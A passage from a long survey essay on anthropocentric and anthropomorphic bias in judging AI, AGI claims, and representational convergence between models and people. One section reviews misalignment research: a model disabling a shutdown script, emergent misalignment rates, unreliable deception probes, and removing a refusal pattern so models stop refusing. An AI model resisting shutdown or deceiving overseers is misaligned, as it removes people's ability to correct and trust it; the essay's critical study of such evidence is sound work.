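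Millière and Rathkopf see a real case of this mistake in linguistics. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny that language models have genuine syntactic competence, because the models are statistical systems that learned by predicting the next word. Millière and Rathkopf answer that growing evidence from inside the networks shows that they represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, although perhaps not by the computations that linguistic theory proposes. A linguist who studies the human language faculty can reasonably say that a model lacks that faculty, and is being chauvinistic only if they conclude that the model therefore has no syntactic competence at all.

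The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already named a related bias, "anthropofabulation", in a 2013 paper on comparisons between species. People with this bias define a psychological term by reference to humans and also overestimate how well humans do. For example, someone might say that a model can't reason because irrelevant details confuse it, without checking how many people the same details confuse. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish this from mechanistic chauvinism, which concerns the process a system uses and doesn't depend on overestimating people. Either bias can lead people to set a standard that no other kind of system could meet.

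An obvious objection is that human cognition looks like the right yardstick, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human cognition. In their view, researchers can use human abilities as a guide to what to look for without making them a condition of having a mind. They call abilities used this way "investigative kinds," a term borrowed from the philosopher Ali Boyle. They also rule out definitions that require a biological brain, since these would settle the question before any experiment. If the research goes well, they expect it to produce new categories that suit machines better than "memory" or "reasoning" do.

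This reply is convincing but incomplete, because human tests can make machines look more capable than they are. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, cite work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues finding that language models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, did worse when the task or the example was improbable in ordinary text. People who write exams for humans have little reason to test for that. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* similarly criticizes systems that answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle in another. This sensitivity is a weakness whether or not people share it, because a general method should work under both wordings.

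Many purposes don't require comparing a machine with a person. *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a proposal in *Science* to judge a system by whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of by how close it is to "human-level". This approach is human-centred, but it doesn't use humans as the standard. For example, a hospital choosing software to read scans can ask how many tumours the software misses.

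### Does a fair comparison show that AGI exists?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from the same concern about bias but argue for a much bolder conclusion, that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, they say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like architecture, or abilities beyond those of people.

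Their positive case rests on three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they can cite a test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which is beyond nearly all humans. Johnson reports that they think leading models have reached the first two tiers, which is more than anyone asks of an individual person.

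They argue that we judge other people by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their replies to several objections. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They don't think intelligence requires a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Some object that models need far more data than a child, and they answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a year. The chess example contradicts Chollet's definition, under which the faster learner is more intelligent.

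Philosophers criticised the argument in the comments at Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and then calls it anthropocentric bias to require a body. If controlling a body is one of those cognitive tasks, the requirement follows from the article's own human-based definition. "Almost all" allows some exceptions, but someone has to decide which tasks to leave out.

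Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could produce any typed conversation without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't be the criterion. He thinks it isn't biased to consider how a system came to behave as it does. His objection is hard to answer as a point about definitions, but it is much weaker as evidence about language models. Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so no system we meet in practice will be one. He also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be smaller than that, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

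*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply published in *Nature* in April, argues that Chen and colleagues treat minds and models as matching black boxes, and that this symmetry is "fictitious". On this view, we have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because we don't fully understand what produces it, whereas for language models we already have a sufficient explanation in the fact that engineers optimised them to predict text. Vannacci adds in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that a system can be too complicated to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle. To establish intelligence, researchers would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain.

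This is partly right, because imitation of human text could explain why an AI's text is human-like, and that explanation isn't available for a crow or an alien. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same point about consciousness. But knowing how engineers trained a network is different from knowing what it learned to do. In Nanda's experiments, the same training produced memorised answers and then a general method for adding, and nobody could have told from the training objective which one the network was using. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Text prediction is also only part of how developers train reasoning models.

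Vannacci's test is also impossible to pass, because every action of a physical system, including a human, has a physical mechanism. If neuroscientists explained every human sentence in terms of nerve cells, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, yet few would credit them with an abstract concept of a person. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human raters about which news sources were reliable, but they used different criteria and gave confident verdicts where the raters held back for lack of evidence. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to fault the models just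 for using different criteria, but being confident without evidence is a fault in people and models alike.

A better reason to doubt the comparison with people is that human abilities tend to occur together, while a language model's needn't, as GPT-5's ten-domain profile showed. Someone who can win an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember what happened yesterday, so we don't test for that before crediting a person with general intelligence, and modest evidence is enough. Equal test results therefore support different conclusions about a person and a model, and the model needs testing on abilities we would take for granted in a person.

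Chen and colleagues show that several popular arguments against machine intelligence would also disqualify people. That doesn't establish that AGI exists under every reasonable definition, and there are good arguments for some of the definitions they set aside, such as Chollet's.

### Human words for machine behaviour

The opposite error, anthropomorphic bias, is easy to make because the vocabulary of AI research is full of human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng tried to measure how often researchers write about their systems as if they were people. They used a score called AnthroScore, which hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model predict a pronoun to replace it:

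A = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

If the predicted probability is 0.06 for "he" or "she" and 0.02 for "it", the ratio is 3, so its logarithm is positive and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. Ibrahim and Cheng counted abstracts with at least one such sentence.

Among 158,847 computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, the share using anthropomorphic language rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language processing, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. In that collection, papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates, and those on traditional subjects such as syntax had some of the lowest.

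The count includes both justified and unjustified descriptions, and only the unjustified ones are biased. Some of the increase may be because AI systems now do things that only people used to do, such as answering questions.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind the words. They identify five and suggest an alternative to each.

| Area | Assumption | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
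| Training | Human-like methods work best | Let a model reason in its internal activity instead of in sentences |
| Alignment | A safe model must reason about human values | Specify what its role permits and keep its outputs within set limits |
| Evaluation | Human-style tests measure ability | Design tests around the known weaknesses of models |
| Interpreting behaviour | Human-like behaviour deserves human judgements or implies intentions | Treat it as a simulation and look for causes in the training |
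| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured forms and guided steps |

They claim that researchers rely too much on anthropomorphic thinking and neglect other options. They don't want to abolish it, and they credit it with useful ideas such as chain of thought.

The paper's example about reasoning is persuasive, because researchers have built models that reason without words, and one study found that examples made of random text fragments could improve results as much as worked reasoning did. Its claim about tokens, the pieces into which a program splits text before a model reads it, is less persuasive. The paper calls the usual word-like pieces an anthropomorphic choice and recommends raw bytes, but common splitting programs choose pieces by how often characters occur together, whether or not the result looks natural to people. The paper also says that readers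 label an output a "hallucination" according to whether it is useful rather than whether it is correct, but an invented court case is false whether or not a reader finds it useful.

### Evidence for "intention" and "deception"

Human terms matter most when they describe a danger. A report that a model "deceived" its testers may affect whether a company releases the model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine studies of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) and argue that many of these studies need stronger evidence for the human terms they use.

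"Deception" and "power-seeking" both depend on "intention", which has no agreed technical definition. Suppose a model disables a script that was about to shut it down. It may have been following an ambiguous instruction, acting out a familiar story about robots, finishing its task out of a habit that training had rewarded, or pursuing a goal of its own. Only the last explanation fits the word "self-preservation" well. Gupta and colleagues report that, in a published case of this kind, later investigators traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

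One proposal is to match claims to three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects, such as leaving people with false beliefs. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires researchers to change the supposed cause and observe the result. Claims about intention need causal evidence, but many studies that use the word "intention" have only behavioural evidence.

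Gupta and colleagues also ran their own experiments, some of them on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other AI models usually grade the answers. When Gupta and colleagues regraded identical answers with different graders and slightly different cut-offs, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of a few per cent therefore has to rule out that any odd training data would produce a similar rate.

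Another experiment tested probes, which are simple programs meant to detect deception from a network's internal activity. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, giving wrong answers as part of a game, or translating somebody else's lie. They seem to respond partly to deception as a topic or to the presence of a falsehood, neither of which is enough for deceit.

One objection is that waiting for better evidence could be disastrous, and that industries from tobacco to fossil fuels have used calls for more research to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, incident reports and further investigation. They object only to describing uncertain findings as settled. That seems right, and behaviour can be shown to be harmful without proving intent. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the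 company needs to stop it whether or not the agent meant any harm.

The same standard should apply to deflationary explanations. "The model was only role-playing" and "it was only confused" are also claims about why it behaved as it did, and a sceptic who makes them without testing them has no more evidence than someone who says it was "scheming". Researchers can sometimes find a cause of a model's behaviour without settling any question about its mind, such as whether it objects to a request. Gupta and colleagues praise a 2024 study of why models refuse harmful requests, which found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to control refusal. When the researchers removed this pattern, the models stopped refusing, while their scores on general tests hardly changed.

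## Why would capable AI come to resemble the human mind, or fail to?

Fair tests can show how human-like a system is today. To predict whether more capable systems will be more human-like, we also need to know how capability and human-likeness are related. Researchers and forum writers have offered several reasons to expect them to rise together, and others have offered reasons to expect the opposite.

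Most of these arguments support a narrower conclusion than people draw from them. Some are reasons to expect AI models to resemble one another, but the models could all work in a way that no person does. Others concern only representations, or only motives. And some stop applying once a machine does a task better than any person, because there is no longer a human example to match.

### Training on human text

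The simplest argument is that language models will think like people because they learn from what people write. Cannell, a programmer who writes on the forum LessWrong, defends it in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) by comparing training to distillation. To distil a network, engineers train a second network to reproduce its outputs for many inputs, without giving it access to the first network's connections. Cannell thinks that training a model on internet text distils human minds in the same way, with the text as their output, so the model becomes a partial copy of them.

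For this to work, text has to carry enough information about the thinking behind it. Engineers can give a network any input and record the result, but they can't do that with the people who wrote the text on the internet. A published proof also leaves out the author's false starts.

For a model to learn to think like the writer, doing so also has to be the easiest way to predict the text, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose someone picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them and takes different steps. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need abilities that the writers lacked.

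Cannell says his view correctly predicted that language models would share human quirks, such as susceptibility to flattery and trouble with multiplication. Trouble with multiplication is poor evidence for this view, because a computational bottleneck would make long calculations hard even for a model that had not learned from people. The example is also out of date, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the ten-domain score. Susceptibility to flattery is better evidence, because it is hard to see why a machine would have it without learning from people.

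Unlike several of the others, the argument predicts that AI will resemble people. It is strongest for behaviour, which text records most directly, and it weakens for abilities beyond any human's, since no text shows a person using them. It also depends on post-training leaving the resemblance largely intact.

### Natural abstractions

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that the physical world has natural summaries, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. The hypothesis would apply even to a machine that had never read human writing.

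One of his examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. A tiny error in measuring one ball grows with every collision, until the measurement is useless for predicting where the balls are. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these three quantities help predict the box's later effect on something far away.

The general idea is that distant systems are independent once the summary is known:

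P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) P(Y | S)

For a gear in a gearbox, X is the position of every atom in the gear, Y is the state of another gear at the far end, and S is the first gear's angle. Once an engineer knows the angle, learning more about the atoms doesn't help predict the other gear's state.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems have such summaries, that people's everyday concepts are those summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will use them. The division is useful because AI systems could all settle on the same concepts while people used different ones. The tools for testing the hypothesis did not exist when he wrote. He proposed simulating a physical system, calculating which information matters at a distance, and checking whether people recognise the result. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) later formalised proofs of several of his theoretical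 results, but criticised the project's progress and methods.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) offers a reason why different learners, including brains and deep networks, might come to summarize the world in similar ways. A system with limited resources has to compress what it observes in order to predict, and the summaries worth keeping are those that still work when conditions change. The paper adds that these summaries need not match the real causes of things unless further conditions hold, including that the learner encounters many interventions. For example, photographs can show that open umbrellas go with wet streets, but not that closing the umbrellas would leave the streets wet.

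A commenter under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that abstractions already differ between languages, cultures and academic fields, even though people have nearly identical brains. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. That example is only weak evidence against a hypothesis about approximate agreement, since Russian and English speakers easily agree on what cups and dogs are.

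The point about academic fields is more serious, because the right summary depends on what someone wants to predict. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by its energy, volume and number of molecules, but a perfumer needs to know which molecules they are. A machine that predicts things people have never tried to predict may need concepts we have no words for.

So the hypothesis supports the view that models' representations resemble each other and ours, for the parts of the world that both models and people deal with. It has much less bearing on the other levels. A machine could have our concept of a tree without reasoning about trees as we do or caring whether they survive. A machine that surpasses human ability should keep the everyday concepts and add others.

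### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

In 2021, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

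Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about neural networks, which arrange their units in successive layers. They define two degrees of likeness. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if a fixed linear formula converts A's activity into B's for every input:

z_B = T z_A + a

Here z_A and z_B are the lists of unit activities, T is a table of fixed multipliers, and a is a list of constants. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale.

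The first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers on a hard enough task, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier layer. This is because of the nonlinear step between layers, which in one common design replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose network A has two units with activities x and y, while network B's two units have activities x + y and x − y. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer because adding, subtracting and rescaling can convert either pair into the other. After the nonlinear step, those operations no longer work.

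| Input (x, y) | A after the step | B after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Any linear formula that fits the first three rows turns A's (1, 1) into (0, 2), but B has (2, 0). No linear formula fits all the rows, so networks that still match at the next layer can't have mixed their units in this way.

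The number of units that must match depends on the difficulty of the task. If a layer has d units and the task requires the nonlinear step of at least m of them, then at least a fraction m/d of the units must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if the task requires 80 out of 100 units, at least 80% must match.

A further theorem applies to minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units. If two of them match at the last layer compared, their earlier layers match too, except in cases that randomly chosen connection strengths would have zero probability of producing. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that resemblance between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They acknowledge that researchers still have to check whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training steers networks towards the exceptions.

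Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems only compare solutions to the same task. (The Platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different tasks also come to represent the world alike, is a separate claim.) A brain may well count as another solution to a vision model's task, since people also recognise objects. It is much less clear that a brain is a solution to a language model's task, since no person has had to predict the next word of most of the internet.

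The same condition limits the theorems' relevance to human resemblance to tasks that people can do. If no person can do a task, the human brain isn't one of its solutions. AI systems that can do it might be very similar to one another, but the theorems give no reason to expect them to resemble the human brain.

### The brain's efficiency

Cannell also argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is already nearly as efficient as physics allows, any economical AGI will have to be brain-like.

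Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reliable signals need more, and Cannell estimates how much energy the brain's wiring and connections would need to do their work reliably. He concludes that the brain, which by his figures runs on about 10 watts, is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a machine of its size. A graphics processor from 2021 used about 300 watts for what he considers similar computing throughput. He expects AGI to use data and computation much as brains do, and to need something like an upbringing.

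One weakness is that developers can pay for inefficiency. Commenters under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* point out that a company could build an artificial brain the size of a factory, and that a jet flies faster than a bird and carries more passengers, even if the bird uses less energy per mile. One commenter says Cannell accepts that energy is not the tightest constraint on early AGI.

The step from hardware to mind is a bigger weakness. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out the efficiency of the brain's software, so at most it gives a reason to expect AI to resemble the brain in what Marr called the physical medium. Similar hardware doesn't guarantee similar thinking, since mice and people think differently despite having much the same kind of nerve cell.

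Cannell's own figures also suggest that a given computing budget allows more than one design. He estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, while GPT-3 trained on about 50 lifetimes' worth and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000. He notes that roughly the same budget could train a brain-sized model for one lifetime or a model a hundred times smaller for much longer, with different results. Developers have mostly chosen the smaller model and longer training. The argument may be stronger for robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

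### The space of possible minds

The oldest argument against expecting AI to resemble the human mind is that minds could take many forms. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, rejected a single dividing line between things with and without minds, and urged researchers to explore the variety of designs in animals and machines. Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, quotes Sloman's statement that "clearly there is not just one sort of mind." Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

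In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity by default, wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. If human minds are only a tiny fraction of possible minds, an AI seems unlikely to resemble them.

But we can't infer how likely any part of the space is from its size. There are infinitely many whole numbers, though an ordinary die lands on only six of them. The likelihood depends on which designs developers produce, and they don't pick designs at random. Quintin Pope replies along these lines in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects real AI systems to occupy a small corner of the space too, and to be closer to us because they learn mostly from human writing.

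Pope's reply is convincing about systems built the way today's are, but less so about systems that developers might build in other ways. The argument from mind space still shows that any resemblance to human minds needs a cause, so someone who expects an AI to share a particular human trait should be able to say what would produce it.

### Limits that machines don't share

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human thought has its familiar form because people have limited time, computation and communication. He adds that machines need not share these limits, which is a reason to expect AI to differ from the human mind.

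A person has less than a million hours in which to learn everything, and has to learn some things much faster. Recognising a tiger, for example, can't require thousands of examples, because a person would be unlikely to survive that many encounters. People therefore rely on strong built-in or early-learned expectations about what the world is like. GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

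Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Griffiths describes this with rational metareasoning, a theory that treats thinking as something with a price. A sensible thinker chooses the computation c that maximises

V(c) − cost(c)

where V(c) is the expected value of the best action that c identifies. Suppose a rule of thumb leads to an action worth 8 and costs a person 1, while an exhaustive search leads to one worth 10 and costs 5. The rule of thumb wins by 7 to 5. If a machine can compute at a tenth of the cost, the search wins by 9.5 to 7.9. Both have chosen rationally, and they have chosen different methods.

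The Rubik's cube is an example of this. Computer scientists have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every starting position, but those solutions form a huge table with little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but they fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths suggests that Go players similarly found AI moves alien because the moves served a small expected advantage many turns later instead of a recognisable subgoal.

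The cube also shows that the argument about hard tasks leaves out how a task is made harder. Requiring a machine to solve every position within 20 moves instead of 50 makes the task harder and rules out the human method. Limiting the machine's memory or computation would also make the task harder, but would push it towards a method more like the booklet's.

The limit on communication has similar effects. People need language and teaching because they can't copy what they know from one brain to another, whereas developers can copy a trained network in full.

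Griffiths allows that some machines could come to resemble us. A space probe that has to act alone, on little power and with a slow connection to Earth, would face many of our limits and might develop similar habits. He also grants that because all vertebrates share these limits, these limits alone can't explain how people differ from mice.

Current language models have far more data than a person, but their computation for each answer is still limited. They also learn from text written by people, who need subgoals and rules of thumb, and may pick up those habits without needing them. If Griffiths is right, the models' internal steps will become less human-like as computation gets cheaper, unless learned habits or deliberate design preserve the resemblance.

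### What evolution and training reward

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that a sufficiently capable problem-solver need not resemble an animal, though he accepts that people could build AI systems like us. An animal has one body, one point of view and one sequence of actions, and its ancestors were those that survived long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such history. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, stop them all in the evening, and start again in the morning.

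This matters most for motives, such as a wish to go on existing, and for whether an AI is a single continuing individual. It has little bearing on whether a machine recognises chairs as we do. Even for motives, it removes only one possible reason for them to resemble ours. A model could still learn to act out self-preservation from human stories, and a system with almost any long-term goal has a practical reason to avoid being switched off.

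Developers increasingly select AI systems for correct results. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a method taught in schools receives no more reward than one that no person has ever used.

Training that rewards strange and familiar methods equally doesn't push a model towards either, though people sometimes conclude that it makes models alien. A reasoning model also starts as a base model that has learned from human text, so the first methods it tries will often be human ones. It should move away from them only where something else works better or uses fewer resources. That is more likely on problems where human methods are poor than on those where people have already found a method that is hard to improve.

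Models trained on outcomes might still come to resemble one another. If only a few methods solve a hard problem, separate models may learn the same one, whether or not people use it.

### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments can all be true because they concern different levels. A model could share our concepts but use its own methods and have no wish to survive. The best evidence will come from cases where the arguments lead to different predictions. If likeness depends on human text, a model that learns only from images or games should be much less human-like than a language model. If natural abstractions exist, such a model would still share some of our concepts. Systems that exceed human ability also provide evidence, because likeness that comes from imitation should be weaker in them.

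| Argument | Will models resemble each other? | Will they resemble people? | Main level | Above human ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Yes, if they learn from similar text | Yes | Behaviour | Likeness to people weakens |
| Natural abstractions | Yes | Yes, where people use the same summaries | Representations | Shared concepts remain, and new ones appear |
| Hard tasks | Yes, on the same task | Only on tasks that people also solve | Representations | Models stay alike, but may differ from people |
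| Brain efficiency | Yes, where energy is costly | Yes, in hardware and use of data | Physical medium | Likeness continues, since the physics is the same |
| Space of possible minds | Not without a cause | Not without a cause | All | No change |
| Human limits | Yes, if they face the same limits | Only if they face human limits | Internal steps | Likeness to people falls as computation gets cheaper |
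| No animal evolution | No prediction | Not by default | Motives | No change |
| Training on outcomes | Yes, if few methods work | Only where human methods work best | Internal steps | Likeness to people falls where better methods exist |

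## Do AI models come to represent the world alike, and as people do?

As AI models improve, they tend to agree more with each other about which things are similar, but researchers dispute how far this agreement extends. Evidence that models represent things as people do is less consistent, and some of the closest matches come from models trained to imitate human judgements. Neither comparison shows that systems use their representations in the same way. For example, two programs could encode a chessboard identically but choose their moves differently.

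### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either one come to represent the same reality behind them.

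Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that push models to represent the world like each other, though none is specifically about resembling people. The first is the number of tasks a model must do. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, which extends the previous section's argument about hard tasks. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely than a small one to get close to it. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many convoluted ways, but training tends to favour simple ones.

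For an idealised world, they also work out what the shared representation would be. Suppose a network learns by distinguishing pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Its best representation f then satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

The left side is the similarity that the network assigns to a and b, P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, and c is a constant. Suppose umbrellas are present 1% of the time, rain 2% of the time, and both 0.5% of the time. If they were unrelated, both would be present 0.02% of the time. The ratio of 0.5% to 0.02% is 25, and its natural logarithm is about 3.2.

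If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for words, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. But real pictures and sentences don't match one to one, and Huh and colleagues concede that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared vision models shown 1,024 images from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the images. Earlier, Jack Merullo and colleagues had joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear formula, and the combination could describe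 pictures and answer questions about them.

### Counting shared neighbours

The main measure in these experiments is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Researchers give two networks the same n items and list, for each item, the k others that each network represents most similarly. For item i, the overlap between networks A and B is the share of the two lists that matches:

overlap(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

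The score is the average over all items and runs from 0 to 1. Researchers in this field call a high score "alignment", a usage unrelated to whether an AI has good values.

Two networks can be compared on the words dog, wolf, cat, fox and car by counting how many of a word's two nearest neighbours (k = 2) they share. The nearest neighbours of "dog" are wolf and cat in one network and wolf and fox in the other, so the overlap is 1/2. That is no better than chance, because picking two of the other four words at random would give an average overlap of k/(n − 1) = 2/4, where n is the number of words. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline.

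In the Wikipedia test, with n = 1,024 and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but still fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from full overlap is noise or a real difference.

### Large networks can look alike by chance

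A popular alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items instead of a short list of neighbours. For each network, researchers make a table of how similar its representations of each pair of items are. They subtract the averages from each table and calculate how well the two tables match, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the size of a network inflates such scores in two ways. The first is through width, the number of units in a layer. The CKA that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly with d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items. With many units and few items, unrelated items all end up about equally far apart. Any two tables then look alike because each contains little except each item's similarity to itself.

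Comparisons between deeper networks are also more likely to produce a high similarity score by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that images no longer go with the right ones, and calculate the best score again, many times over. Let τ be a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score s is

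s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose a small model scores 0.28 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model scores 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20. Both get a calibrated score of 0.2, so the large model's apparent advantage was due to chance.

They applied this method to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using the same Wikipedia items. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance is tiny and doesn't depend on the network's width. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

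### Ten neighbours out of 15 million

An item's nearest neighbour in these tests may not be very similar to it. In a set of 1,024 items, two models may both pair a photograph of a violin with one of a guitar only because the set has no second violin. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the set to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a language model's nearest neighbours and a vision model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

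With so many items to choose from, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model may pick the same car model from any angle. Both choices are sensible. Agreement remained between models of the same kind, such as two language models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger set.

When Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% of neighbours, so that the list grew with the set, the agreement between images and text held steady. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

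They also checked whether the original trend had continued. Language models that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than those in the 2024 study were no closer to the vision models than the original trend's best performers, so the trend seemed to have levelled off. The trend partly continued when the measure of ability was closer to plain text prediction. This is some of the most direct evidence against steady convergence, but all the vision models came from one family, DINOv2, and a better vision model might have allowed closer agreement.

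### Relations and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ both in how much of the arrangement they cover and in what they measure. Neighbour overlap uses only which items are neighbours, while CKA also depends on how similar the items are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues changed both at once, and so couldn't tell which mattered.

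They separated the two by using a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. For the five words above, one network's tree might link dog to wolf, wolf to fox, dog to cat, and cat to car. Another's might link dog to wolf, dog to fox, fox to cat, and cat to car. The trees share two of their four links. Because a tree links every item, including the car, it captures some of the overall arrangement without using exact distances.

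After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with the size of the model, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then counted a shared link for less if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, corrected for overall scale. τ now sets how much disagreement the test allows. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

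At those three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap fell almost identically. Some fall was inevitable, because the stricter settings penalise any mismatch. More importantly, the rise in overlap with model size also flattened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

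### Calibrating the best of many layers

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these papers reach different verdicts partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. Two networks can match on every neighbour and every link in the tree, yet differ on CKA if one of them stretches the longer distances. In the real models they examined, however, such stretching explained almost none of the difference between images and text.

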